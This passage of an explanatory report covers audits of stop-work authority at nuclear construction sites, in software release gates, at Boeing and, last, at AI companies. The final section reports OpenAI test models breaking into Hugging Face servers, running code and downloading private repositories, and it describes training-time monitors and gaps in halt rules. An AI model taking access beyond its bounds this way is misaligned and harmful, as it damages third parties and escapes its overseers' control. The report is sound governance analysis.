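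The auditor also needs to ask foremen and crew members these questions from their side. For example, if an inspector tells you to stop and your own boss tells you to carry on, whom do you obey? The auditor can then compare the answers of an inspector and a foreman who work together. If the inspector expects to be obeyed instantly and the foreman expects to finish the truckload, a dispute is likely, even though each answer might sound acceptable alone.

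Supervisors should describe the last time they lifted an inspector's stop and how they decided to. A supervisor who can't remember doing so may always have backed the inspectors, or may not count a quick word with the foreman as lifting a stop.

Random interviews quickly reveal whether many holders of stop-work authority don't know they have it. If 20 per cent are unaware, the chance that 14 interviews all reach people who do know is 0.8^14, or about 4 per cent, so the chance of finding at least one unaware holder is about 96 per cent. If only 10 per cent are unaware, it takes 29 interviews to reach 95 per cent.

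These figures assume a large workforce. At a site with 30 inspectors, six of whom are unaware, 14 interviews would find at least one of the six about 99 per cent of the time. On a large site, if all 14 people interviewed are aware, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about one holder in five is unaware.

The sample also has to be random. If a manager supplies the names, the arithmetic no longer applies. The auditor should draw them from the site's list of entry badges, which includes subcontractors. Even a random draw can miss a small group. If 10 of 100 inspectors work nights, 14 interviews will leave out the night shift about one time in five. When ignorance probably differs between shifts or employers, the auditor should sample each group separately.

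Interviews are better at measuring what people know than how they act. Most people would like to think they would stop a bad pour, and they may say so to an auditor who could repeat their answers to management. It helps to interview people privately, promise not to record their names, and ask about the last real disagreement instead of an imaginary one. The auditor should finish the interviews within a day or two, before people start to compare the questions.

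### Follow past stops from the order to the restart

Next the auditor reconstructs what happened after real stops. If there were only a dozen in the past year, it makes sense to examine them all. For each one, the auditor establishes when the inspector gave the order, when the crew stopped, who decided that work could resume, and on what evidence.

The stop-work log is only a starting point, because the people who keep it may have been parties to the dispute. The concrete supplier's delivery tickets are more useful, since they often record when each truck began to unload. If the inspector called a stop at 10.10 and a truck began unloading into the same wall at 10.25, pouring continued after the stop. Photographs, crane records and text messages can also help show whether work continued.

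The auditor should also check whether the inspector faced retaliation after the stop. A supervisor may uphold a stop but leave the inspector off the overtime list later that week. Work assignments, pay and appraisals over the following six months may show a pattern, although one poor appraisal has many possible explanations.

Some overrides rightly correct an inspector's mistake, so the auditor should check who made the decision, whether the crew waited for it, and whether the reasons make technical sense. A construction manager who reversed the order by telephone, without seeing the wall, was the wrong person to decide and probably lacked sound technical reasons.

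A record in which supervisors upheld every stop can also mislead, because inspectors who expect to lose arguments may stop work only when the fault is too obvious for anyone to object. Stops that are quickly reversed are rarely logged, so the auditor can ask interviewees which stops they remember and check the log for each one. If they describe ten and the log contains four, the six missing stops deserve the most attention.

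### Look for faults that nobody stopped

To find cases in which an inspector saw a fault and kept quiet, the auditor needs a list of trigger events as well as the stop-work log. A trigger event is any occasion that met the written conditions for a stop, whether or not anyone called one.

The auditor looks for evidence in records made for other purposes, such as nonconformance reports written after a pour, repair orders, requests to engineers to accept work as it stands, and photographs of voids found when the formwork came off. Each of these records a fault that may have been visible earlier. For each fault, the auditor asks who was present at the time, what they could have seen and whether stopping would still have helped.

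Suppose that a year's records at Site A reveal 40 trigger events. Inspectors stopped work six times, and managers overrode two of the stops. Site B also had six stops and two overrides, but only eight trigger events. (Both sites are invented.)

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger events | 40 | 8 |
| Stops | 6 | 6 |
| Overrides | 2 | 2 |
| Share of trigger events that led to a stop | 15% | 75% |
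| Share that led to a stop that held | 10% | 50% |

If a manager reported only "six stops, four upheld," the two sites would look identical. A trend would also be ambiguous. If Site A's stops fell to three the next year, its inspectors may have become less willing to stop work, or its crews may have made far fewer mistakes. The auditor can judge which explanation is more likely only from the number of trigger events.

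The 34 events at Site A without a stop need a closer look before anyone blames the inspectors. Perhaps in 19 of them the inspector spoke to the foreman and the crew moved the bars before the trucks arrived, so a formal stop would have added nothing. In the other 15, the crew covered the fault. Assuming both overrides were wrong, they bring the number of times work went ahead over a fault to 17 out of 40, which is the figure the licensee should worry about.

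Six stops are also too few to measure how often managers override inspectors. Managers overrode two of the six, or 33 per cent, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 78 per cent. The auditor should describe the two cases in detail and leave the percentage out of the report.

The list of trigger events will be incomplete, because some faults are still hidden under concrete. Two auditors who search the records separately can estimate how many events they have missed. If one finds 32 events and the other finds 24, with 16 on both lists, they have found 40 different events between them. The second auditor found half of the first one's events (16 of 32). If that auditor also found about half of all the events, the total is about 48, and about eight are on neither list. The true total is probably higher, because both auditors tend to find the obvious faults and miss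 the well-hidden ones.

Hindsight can also distort the auditor's judgement. A void looks obvious once the formwork is off, but the inspector saw only wet concrete. The auditor should count an event only if a competent inspector could have seen the fault at the time. The auditor should also ask an inspector from another site, who doesn't know how the cases turned out, to check a few of these judgements.

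### Watch a stop, or rehearse one

Seeing an inspector stop a crew would be the most direct evidence, but an auditor may wait a long time to see it. If six of Site A's 200 pours a year end in a stop, an auditor who attends ten pours has about a 26 per cent chance of seeing a stop. Unannounced visits are still worthwhile, because they show how crews treat inspectors during smaller disagreements.

A rehearsal involves less waiting. With the licensee's and site safety manager's agreement, the inspector orders a crew to stop before the trucks arrive, without telling the foreman that it is an exercise. The auditor times how long the crew takes to stop and notes whether anyone asks for a form or calls a manager to get the order reversed. A second exercise can test the restart. The construction manager asks the duty QA manager to lift the stop without offering evidence, and the auditor checks whether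 the duty QA manager refuses.

Rehearsals should not use faults planted in permanent work, where people might forget to remove them, or take place during a live pour, when a delay could leave a cold joint in the wall. The auditor also needs an agreed phrase that ends the exercise immediately if real danger appears.

A crew that ignores an inspector during a drill, when stopping wouldn't delay the job, is very unlikely to obey when stopping would lose a day's work. Obeying during a drill is weaker evidence of how the crew would normally act, because the foreman may guess that it's a test and nobody has to turn away a concrete delivery. Running the drill late on a Friday, on a job already behind schedule, would make it somewhat more realistic.

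### What NRC inspectors check now

The NRC's inspectors carry out parts of such an audit. The NRC's *Quality Assurance Program Implementation During Construction and Pre-Construction Activities* (2022) explains how to inspect the QA programme of a power reactor under construction, criterion by criterion. The procedure, which the NRC still listed in September 2026, allows about 866 hours of inspection in the first year, including 18 on organisation (Criterion I) and 32 on the general QA programme, where the questions about stopping work appear.

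In the document check, inspectors check whether the licensee's procedures allow a designated person or position on site to stop unsatisfactory work, and whether they provide for stopping similar work elsewhere. Cost and schedule must not override safety, and each stop must go into the corrective action programme. Inspectors also read roughly five documented delegations of authority and look at how managers recorded the most recent ones, including in memoranda and emails.

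The check on practice is less thorough. The suggested sample is two sets of stop-work documents, which inspectors get from the licensee's own QA staff. They verify that designated QA personnel on site stopped the work and that the affected managers were told promptly. The instructions don't require inspectors to check whether the crew obeyed, who let the work resume, or how often there was reason to stop work but nobody did.

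For Criterion I, the NRC suggests interviewing five people who perform QA functions and five who do not. If 20 per cent of QA staff did not know they could stop work, five random interviews with QA staff would include at least one of them about 67 per cent of the time. If 10 per cent did not know, the figure would be 41 per cent. The interviews cover roles and responsibilities in general, so an inspector might not ask about stopping work. But inspectors can interview more people than the guidance suggests, and the procedure tells them to concentrate on watching construction as it happens, when they might see someone stop work.

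NRC's newer, shorter procedure, *Inspections of Quality Assurance Program Implementation During Construction* (2025), covers non-power facilities such as research reactors, which do not have to follow Appendix B. It allows 40 to 80 hours in total. Inspectors still interview staff about their roles, their independence and how managers document delegations, but the part on the QA programme no longer includes a check on stop-work documents. A lighter inspection is reasonable for a smaller hazard, though reading two stop-work files would have added little time.

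The NRC introduced a different oversight programme for new power reactors in 2026. It expects many of these projects to do less risk-significant work on site, so its inspectors will also visit factories that assemble large reactor parts. The authority of factory inspectors, like those at Lake Charles, will therefore matter more. The number of inspection areas and samples will depend on a reactor's size and technology, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Publishes Initial Revisions to New Nuclear Construction Inspection Program Guidance* (2026). One of the new procedures, the NRC's *Engineering, Design, and Fabrication Requirements* (2026), took effect in July. Its objectives cover whether designs, fabrication, drawings and records meet their requirements, but do not mention stop-work authority.

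Since 2025 the agency has also guided inspectors at operating plants towards taking the minimum number of samples in each procedure, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Smaller samples may be adequate for equipment with a long record, but they are much less suited to finding a single shift on which nobody obeys the inspector.

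Another change affects the search for trigger events. Under NRC's *Dispositioning Advanced Power Reactor Construction Noncompliances* (2026), a fault that a company finds and corrects through its own QA programme counts as minor, and NRC inspectors will not normally document it. In some cases workers may correct a fault immediately without entering it in a tracking system. This sensibly rewards companies for finding their own mistakes, but it may leave an auditor without records of small faults, as at Vogtle, unless the licensee keeps a simple count of those that crews fix on the spot. The exemption excludes possible wilful violations, so it should not cover a construction supervisor who knowingly ignores an inspector.

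### What a finding under Criterion I looks like

When NRC inspectors conclude that a company has not met Criterion I, the type of finding depends on the company's role. A licensee receives a notice of violation because the law requires it to meet the criterion. A supplier that has broken only its contract with a licensee receives a notice of nonconformance and must explain how it will correct the problem. Contractors building on the reactor site act as the licensee's agents, so the NRC typically takes enforcement action against the licensee.

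Such findings seem to be rare among suppliers. NRC's *10 CFR 50 Appendix B Notices of Nonconformance (NON) and Violation (NOV)* lists inspections of suppliers and of companies seeking approval for new reactors. It contains seven reports with a Criterion I finding between 2011 and 2023. The companies inspected include a factory making steel parts to embed in concrete at Vogtle and V.C. Summer, a CB&I pipe factory in South Carolina, a battery maker and a company that tests safety-related parts. The list gives the scope of each inspection but not the fault, so it doesn't show whether any of the seven findings concerned stopping work.

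The small number may mean that most suppliers give their QA staff enough authority, or that the criterion is hard to apply. An inspector can check a weld by measuring it against the drawing, but has to use judgement to decide whether staff have "sufficient authority and organizational freedom", and a company can dispute that judgement for months. The NRC also lets its staff drop an issue when the requirements are ambiguous, resolving it would take considerable effort, and its safety significance would be very low at most. A company with a vaguely worded stop-work clause could conceivably benefit from that.

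A finding is easier to defend if it describes one event and cites the company's own QA programme as well as Criterion I, which does not mention stopping work. An auditor might write (the details are invented):

> On 3 March the QC inspector ordered the crew at wall 12 to stop because four reinforcing bars were out of position. The crew placed two more truckloads of concrete. The construction manager then lifted the order by telephone. The QA programme requires crews to stop at once and allows only the duty QA manager to lift a stop.

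The company would have to explain why the crew kept pouring and why the wrong manager made the decision. If the auditor had instead written that "staff lacked a clear understanding of stop-work authority", the company could have responded with a training course without questioning the construction manager.

### Whether an audit can measure willingness to stop

Even a thorough audit can assess people's willingness to stop work only indirectly, from what they say they would do, what they did on past occasions and what they do in an exercise. The decision that matters comes later, when there may be a new manager on site and a larger penalty for delay. Measuring the effectiveness of a QA programme is a broader version of the same problem. Altman and colleagues acknowledged that their study, which drew on case studies of several construction projects, did not develop a way to do this.

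Past conduct is the best guide, particularly if the auditor separates events where stopping work would be cheap from those where it would be expensive. Suppose 25 of Site A's 40 trigger events happened before the concrete trucks arrived, and inspectors stopped work in five of them (20 per cent). In the other 15, concrete was already waiting, and they stopped work in one (7 per cent). Inspectors giving way under pressure could explain this pattern, but with numbers this small, so could chance. The difference would still justify asking the inspectors about the 14 pours they did not stop.

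The licensee needs to know how often bad work goes ahead in front of someone with the power to stop it, and can estimate this at least roughly from the trigger events. The estimate doesn't require knowing whether each inspector was willing to stop the work. In any single case, an inspector who stayed silent may have overlooked the fault, so the auditor has to ask what the inspector saw.

It is easier for an audit to prove that stop-work authority has failed than to prove that it will work. One well-documented case of a crew that kept pouring concrete after an inspector ordered it to stop is enough to show a failure. A clean result covers only the people, dates and costs of delay that the auditor examined. The licensee should therefore repeat the interviews and the rehearsal whenever the site gets a new construction manager or major subcontractor, or falls badly behind schedule, rather than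 wait for the next two-yearly audit.

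## Who can block a software release

An inspector who doubts a wall has to act before the concrete covers it. Software developers can usually undo a release by restoring the previous version, often within minutes, which they call a rollback. They can also limit the harm by giving a new version to a small share of users first. If a faulty release cuts off service for 30 minutes but only 1 per cent of users have it, the loss averaged over all users is 18 seconds, compared with 30 minutes if everyone had it.

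A computer can also block a release. A release gate is a check that software must pass before it reaches users, such as a set of tests or a named person's approval. It resembles a hold point, but the release system enforces it.

A software release gate can be easier to override than an inspector on a construction site. To override an inspector at South Texas, construction supervisors had to get a crew to keep working. A software engineer with the right permissions may need only one click. Someone who can edit the gate doesn't need an override, because they can mark a failing test as optional. The release then passes and looks like any other in the log. A company that wants to know who controls its releases should therefore list the people who can change the gate as well as those who can withhold approval.

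Rolling back a release can't take back customer data that it sent to the wrong people, and may not restore records that it deleted. Developers also can't quickly replace software in aircraft, in cars, or on phones whose owners ignore updates. A company should choose who may block releases like these as carefully as a licensee chooses who may stop a concrete pour.

### How an error budget stops releases

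Software companies have much the same conflict as building sites. Developers want to release new features, while the engineers who keep the service running want fewer changes, because changes cause many of the failures. Google agrees on a stop rule in advance. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out such a rule for an imaginary phone game.

The rule starts with a service level objective, a target for how reliably the service should work. The target is deliberately below 100 per cent. A Google speaker in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives* explains that each step towards perfect reliability costs far more than the last and benefits users less. The error budget is the amount of failure the target permits.

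At 99.9 per cent availability, the error budget is 0.1 per cent, so the service may be down for 43.2 of the 43,200 minutes in 30 days. Thurgood's policy uses a four-week period, which would allow 40.3 minutes, but it counts failed requests instead. A game that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail to answer 1,000 of them. Counting requests gives more weight to outages at busy times, so a ten-minute outage when traffic is three times the average uses as much of the budget as a 30-minute outage at average traffic.

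If the game has exceeded its error budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and fixes for the most urgent bugs, until the service is back within its target. If a single incident uses more than 20 per cent of the budget, or about eight minutes of complete outage at average traffic, the team must investigate and take on at least one top-priority task that addresses the cause.

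An agreement like this removes some of the reasons that inspectors keep quiet. Nobody has to prove that a particular release is dangerous or accuse a colleague of carelessness, because both sides accepted the number before any release was waiting. But the budget measures past failures, so a service can ship a dangerous change after a good month and have to hold back a harmless one after a bad month. The rule still makes sense on average, because changes cause roughly 70 per cent of outages, according to Thurgood. A company needs other checks for any release that could do serious harm.

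The strictest form of the rule is also hard to follow. If the game is down for 50 minutes on 1 March, it stays over budget until the outage drops out of the four-week window at the end of the month, even if it runs perfectly after that. Google Cloud (2018) conceded that a month-long freeze "may not be acceptable" in practice, and advised teams in that position to at least slow their releases drastically. This advice is realistic, but it replaces a number with a judgement about how slow is slow enough, which the team would have to make when its features were already late.

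### Who grants exceptions and settles disputes

Thurgood's policy exempts some types of change but names nobody to grant exceptions, so in practice whoever labels a change decides whether it is exempt. A developer could call a feature an urgent fix, or put it in the same release as a security patch. A company that copies the policy should name someone outside the development team to confirm each label.

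People may also argue about the cause of an outage, because it determines what the team works on. The team must work on reliability if its own code or procedures used up the budget, but it may keep building features if the cause was, for example, a company-wide network fault. The release freeze applies whoever was at fault, so a blameless team may finish features that it can't release, and will probably ask for an exception.

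If people disagree about the calculation or about what the policy requires, the chief technology officer decides. This is quick, and the officer outranks both sides, but he or she may have promised the features to the rest of the company. The policy does not specify whether releases stay frozen during the appeal. They should, for the same reason that a disputed pour should wait.

An anonymous account on the website tianpan.co describes how such a rule can fail. The writer's team set its release system to block releases automatically once the error budget ran out. Engineering leaders demanded an override after one day, and within a week every release had an approved override. The company then let a group of engineering, product and reliability staff decide on each freeze, but the product side always won. Showing the state of the budget in weekly business reviews worked better. This is a single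 story that can't be verified, but it is plausible because nobody faced any consequences for approving an override.

### What the aviation and car standards require

The rules about who checks software are stricter when its failure can kill people. Aviation regulators normally accept DO-178C, published in 2011 by the US standards body RTCA, as the standard for software in aircraft. It requires quality assurance (QA) staff to confirm that developers follow their approved plans and standards, and that they meet the conditions for each stage before starting the next. QA staff must be independent of the developers and have the authority to ensure that the problems they find are corrected.

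QA staff also carry out a conformity review before the developer submits the finished software for certification. They check, among other things, that the records are complete, that the developers have assessed the known problems, and that the exact program can be rebuilt from the stored source code.

The authority to ensure a correction is stronger than the authority in Criterion I of the nuclear rules, which a company could arguably satisfy by letting QA staff recommend one. A QA engineer who must ensure a correction can presumably hold back the release until it is made. But DO-178C does not specify how to halt a release or who prevails in a dispute, so the company's QA plan has to. QA staff also mainly check whether people followed the process, so they may find nothing to object to if the developers wrote the wrong requirements and met them all.

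ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars, is more specific about who must be independent of whom. It grades hazards from A, the least demanding, to D, the most. Before release, an assessor judges whether the system is free of unreasonable risk from malfunctions. For grade D, the assessor's management, resources and authority over the release must be independent of the department that developed the system. For grade C, the assessor need only come from another team and have a different direct superior.

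The assessor recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. After a rejection, the company must correct the problems and repeat the assessment. The assessor cannot order a stop, because someone else approves the release for production. That person may approve it only with sufficient evidence that the system is safe, so a manager who released a car after a rejection would have to sign for it without the evidence the standard requires. Conditional acceptance is easier to abuse, because a company that is behind schedule might start production before it has met the conditions.

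### How Boeing employees came to approve Boeing aircraft

The fullest public record of pressure on people who can block a release comes from Boeing, where the release was a whole aircraft. The problem came to public attention after a flight-control program called MCAS contributed to two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets companies do some of its certification work through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing has taken part since 2009. More than 1,000 Boeing employees, called unit members, inspect aircraft, approve designs and witness tests for the FAA while Boeing pays their salaries. Some issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an aircraft is safe to operate. A unit member who finds that an aircraft does not comply can refuse to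 sign, and Boeing can't deliver the aircraft without a certificate.

On 5 August 2020 the FAA (2020) proposed two penalties over events at Boeing's South Carolina plant. In proposing the larger one, of nearly $1.07 million, the FAA alleged that employees in two ODA units had reported to managers outside the approved ODA structure between November 2017 and July 2019, and that other Boeing managers had pressured unit members or interfered with their work. The smaller penalty, of $184,522, concerned alleged pressure or interference during the inspection of one 787-9 in February 2020. In both cases the FAA found that the unit members had done their duty anyway, so the alleged pressure had not put a non-compliant aircraft into service.

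Boeing and the regulator settled both cases in February 2021. Under the FAA's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Boeing agreed to pay $1,217,854. The FAA's original announcement gave the larger penalty as $1,066,655, but the agreement gives $1,066,665, and only the second figure produces the agreed total ($1,066,665 + $184,522 − $33,333 = $1,217,854). The FAA deducted the $33,333 because, after further reviewing whether the evidence was adequate, it dropped an allegation that Boeing had retaliated against an ODA unit manager for reporting undue pressure. Retaliation seems as hard to prove in aviation as in nuclear construction.

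The payment was part of a $6.6 million package. The rest was for Boeing's failure to meet its obligations under a 2015 agreement, according to the FAA.

### What Congress changed in 2020

In December 2020, Congress added a section to the US Code, *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020), that bars supervisors at companies that make large airliners from interfering with a unit member's approved functions. A supervisor who does so can personally face a civil penalty. The FAA said the new law would also let it impose larger penalties on manufacturers, according to AIN's *Boeing To Pay $6.61 million in FAA Penalties* (2021).

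The law's definition of interference covers "blatant or egregious" conduct, such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would conclude was meant to influence the unit member improperly. It also covers other duties that conflict with the unit member's work for the FAA, which is useful because a manager can undermine an inspection just by giving the inspector too much other work. But quietly giving an awkward unit member a smaller pay rise may not meet either part of the definition.

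Unit members must promptly report interference to an office within the company. That office investigates, then sends the FAA the report and its own findings. The FAA may therefore first learn of a complaint after the company has reached its conclusions.

### What the reviews found

Several government reviews examined the pressure on unit members. In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process for the 737 MAX, but that weaknesses in the process led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The inspector general also concluded that Boeing's ODA structure did not ensure that unit members were independent enough. Boeing (2021) replied that it had significantly changed its safety practices and made progress on several of the recommendations.

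Ian Won, the FAA's manager for Boeing oversight, agreed with the inspector general about independence. He wrote in a letter that Boeing's influence over how unit members are appointed and managed gave "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence" (quoted in Stars and Stripes, 2021).

An expert panel ordered by Congress looked more closely at Boeing's reporting lines, reviewing more than 4,000 pages of company documents and conducting over 250 interviews. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* (February 2024) credited Boeing with a reorganisation that had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones, so for them the change had happened only "on paper".

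The panel also found that pay remained a weak point. Company supervisors who influenced unit members' salaries and careers also took part in the yearly assessments of the members' work for the FAA. Some unit members said they were reassigned without asking to be after they raised concerns about interference. The panel asked for measurements of whether Boeing's reforms were working, but the company did not provide any. The panel did not report how many unit members had experienced each problem, so its interviews are better evidence that the problems existed than of how common they were.

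Some of the overrides came from the regulator. FAA staff told the panel that FAA managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled both a unit member and the FAA team overseeing the ODA, without consulting either. Senate Commerce Committee staff had earlier concluded that Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Moving an approval from the company to the regulator reduces the pressure on the person who signs but does not remove it.

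In its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations. There are signs of improvement since the crashes. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* describes a survey of unit members that Boeing commissioned. Many still perceived pressure or feared retaliation, although the number of concerns seemed to be falling. Nearly a quarter thought pointing out safety issues would lead to retaliation. This is close to the Lake Charles result, though the surveys asked different questions.

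### The 2025 penalty and its outcome

The FAA proposed fines of $3,139,319 against Boeing on 12 September 2025 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024 (FAA, 2025). During that period, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The FAA found hundreds of quality violations at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, and at a supplier's factory in Kansas. It also found that Boeing had sought certificates for two aircraft that were not airworthy.

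According to one finding, a Boeing employee from outside the ODA unit pressured a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had determined that the aircraft did not comply with the applicable standards. The FAA did not say in its announcement whether the member signed, and it gave no separate penalty amount for the interference. It also did not describe the other employee as a supervisor. If the employee was not a supervisor, the personal penalty that Congress created in 2020 would not apply, although the FAA could still act against the company.

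Boeing said it would review the proposed fines and pointed to a safety and quality plan it had begun the year before under FAA supervision, according to Mexico Business News' *Boeing Faces US$3 Million FAA Fine for Safety Issues*. It paid the full amount in January 2026, but the payment was first made public that September, when Shepardson (2026) reported it in *Boeing paid $3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations*. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led a Senate investigation of Boeing, had called the fine inadequate and easy to absorb as a cost of doing business. The FAA had used its full legal penalty authority, so a larger fine would probably have required a change in the law.

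Control over airworthiness certificates may have mattered more to Boeing than the fines. The FAA had stopped the company from issuing them for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. On 29 September 2025, 17 days after proposing the fines, the FAA let Boeing issue some of them again, with the company and the regulator issuing certificates in alternate weeks (FAA, *Boeing Airworthiness Certificates*, 2025). In July 2026, the FAA returned the authority for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2026). Boeing said it would keep working under the FAA's oversight to build safe, high-quality aircraft (Funk, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, 2026).

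The FAA based the decision on eight months of data in which its inspectors and Boeing's unit members had made comparable findings about production quality. The comparison was sensible, because unit members who often gave in to pressure would probably have recorded fewer faults in their weeks than the FAA did in its own. But everyone at Boeing knew that the regulator was comparing the results, and an average can't reveal a rare event. Boeing is now allowed to build up to 47 of the 737 MAX a month, or 564 a year. One improper signature a year would hardly change the average, yet the 2025 finding concerned a single signature.

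While the regulator was issuing the certificates, it had also required Boeing to schedule each inspection, so Boeing could no longer present an aircraft without notice and leave the inspector too little time before delivery. Boeing could apply the same rule to its own unit members, and a software company could set a minimum time between a request for approval and the planned release.

### What an auditor should take from release records

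The general steps for auditing stop-work authority also apply to software releases, but much of the evidence is already in the release system. Computers log most releases to the second, so the auditor starts with better records than an auditor of concrete pours. The auditor should first compare the versions that ran with the versions that passed the gate, to find any that reached users by another route. The auditor should also get the history of changes to the gate, which may show that someone made a test optional an hour before a release and compulsory again the next day.

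Emergency overrides are legitimate when a service is down and a fix can't wait. An auditor can check whether people use them for anything else by reading the code each one released. In a hypothetical example, a company used 80 emergency overrides last year, and 30 of them released ordinary features. If 24 of those 30 fell in the last week of a quarter, deadlines very probably explain them, since an even spread over the 13 weeks of each quarter would put only two or three there. The auditor should then ask who approved the 24 and whether anyone had refused.

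A software auditor can often rebuild an old version of a program and run a test that somebody waived, while a construction auditor can't pour the same wall again. If the test fails because of a real fault, the waiver let that fault through. Some tests fail at random even when the code is sound, and a developer who waived one of these had a fair excuse. But people who get used to ignoring an unreliable test may also ignore it when it detects a real fault, so the team should repair or remove it.

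To find approvals given after release, the auditor should take the approval time from one system and the release time from another, because people may be able to backdate entries in the first. An emergency procedure may allow approval after release, for example within a day. That approval can still catch a mistake, but it can't have blocked the release, so the auditor should count it separately. The auditor should also ask about approvals given seconds after the request, although the approver may have studied the change earlier.

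Last, the auditor should find out how many approvers report to the delivery manager, the person responsible for getting the release out on time. The auditor should use the organisation chart in force on the day of the release, but even that may be wrong, as it was for some of Boeing's engineers, so it is better to ask each approver who wrote their last appraisal, who decides their pay and who would choose them for redundancy. If the answer is the delivery manager, the auditor should check for retaliation against approvers who refused a release. If none of them has ever refused one, the auditor can rerun the tests on a sample of the releases they approved to see whether they should have refused any.

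## Who can halt training or release at an AI company

An AI model can do harm before anyone releases it. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A research model that OpenAI used only internally was the main driver of the intrusion. A check before release could not have prevented this, because nobody was trying to release that model.

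### Which decisions someone can stop

The earliest decision is whether to start a training run. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a later stage, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In many of these tasks the model works as an agent, running code and using tools over many steps, so it can affect other computers while still in training. A required approval before a run starts is a hold point, while halting a run already under way takes stop-work authority in the strict sense.

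A mistaken stop does less damage to a training run than to a concrete pour. Developers save copies of the model as it trains and can usually resume from a recent one, so the stop wastes time and computing power but ruins nothing. Stopping too late can do permanent harm, though, if an agent has already taken data from someone else's system.

Companies also test their models during and after training. The models that broke into Hugging Face were attempting a cybersecurity test, so rules that cover only training and release would not have applied to the most serious incident of the year.

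Internal deployment comes next, often well before public release. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a pause at this stage. Some OpenAI staff using a model built for very long tasks saw failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring, gave users more control and then restored limited access. A company can quickly withdraw a model from its own staff because it controls every account. But the staff who depend on the model will want it back, and some of them may be the people who decide whether to restore access.

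Public release is the decision most like an ordinary software release, and companies have written the most about it.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles models that could cause severe harm. In August 2026, OpenAI was still applying the framework but announced that it would revise it. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews each new model's test results and safeguards and recommends whether to release it. The chief executive or their designee makes the decision.

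The Safety Advisory Group has no stop-work authority because it can only make recommendations. It cannot block a release by refusing to agree, since leadership can decide without its participation, and the framework states that the group has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The group can ask for more testing, which delays a release for as long as the chief executive is willing to wait.

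There are two arguments for letting the chief executive decide. A single decision-maker is easier to hold responsible, and a group that could block a release by never finishing its review would have a veto it didn't have to defend. But the chief executive is also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors. Criterion I of the nuclear rules is meant to keep those pressures away from the people who judge quality.

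OpenAI's board can overrule the chief executive, Sam Altman. It works partly through a Safety and Security Committee, created in May 2024 to advise it. The committee's first members included Altman and several senior staff, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, so they could have been reviewing their own decisions. By that September, Altman had left the committee and OpenAI had made it an independent body that could stop releases, according to The Verge Today's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*.

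The 2025 framework is less clear about the committee's own power. The committee may review decisions and demand reports, but the framework gives "the Board" the power to reverse decisions. If the committee wanted to stop a launch and the other directors disagreed, each side could find support in the text. The board can also use its power only if somebody tells the directors in time. They could delay a launch planned for next month, but they are too far from the work to halt an agent while it is breaking into a server.

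The framework has a stricter rule for models with "Critical" capabilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must "halt further development" of these models until it has specified good enough safeguards. On 7 August 2026 the company announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out this level in Astra, an upcoming model. It introduced stricter security controls and paused the internal activities that did not yet meet them, but did not halt all work on Astra.

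OpenAI could argue that the new controls were the safeguards the rule required, so work that met them could continue. One could also read the rule as requiring all development to stop until the Safety Advisory Group had judged the controls sufficient. The framework names nobody below the chief executive who could stop the work while people argued over the two readings. A foreman can exploit the same gap in a badly drafted clause about concrete, but here the company wrote the clause, interprets it and bears the cost of obeying it.

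OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, does not fill the gap. It assigns responsibility to two of the group's companies and refers readers back to the 2025 framework for detail on who decides about deployment.

#### Approval to start a run

In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for the evidence it wants before training a frontier model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, summarises them as calling for written dissents, a way to pause a run and return to an earlier version, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If each of the three can refuse, this is a hold point, and a stronger check than the release process, where safety staff only advise. OpenAI said it was still building towards the full scheme. Mowshowitz would also require approval from the board and ordinary technical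 staff, so that the approvals do not all come from one level of management.

The head of safety's signature is the strongest check when that person does not report to the people who want the run to start. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, an article in the small newsletter aidatumpoint, reports that OpenAI merged safety and research in 2026 under a vice president who reports to the chief research officer. If that is right, a head of safety who refuses to approve a run is refusing their own superiors. But the merger may have helped safety staff learn about problems sooner, since they work more closely with the people training the models.

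#### Power to stop a run in progress

OpenAI's closest equivalent to an inspector's authority appears in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). Automated monitors track a model's actions during training and testing. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity".

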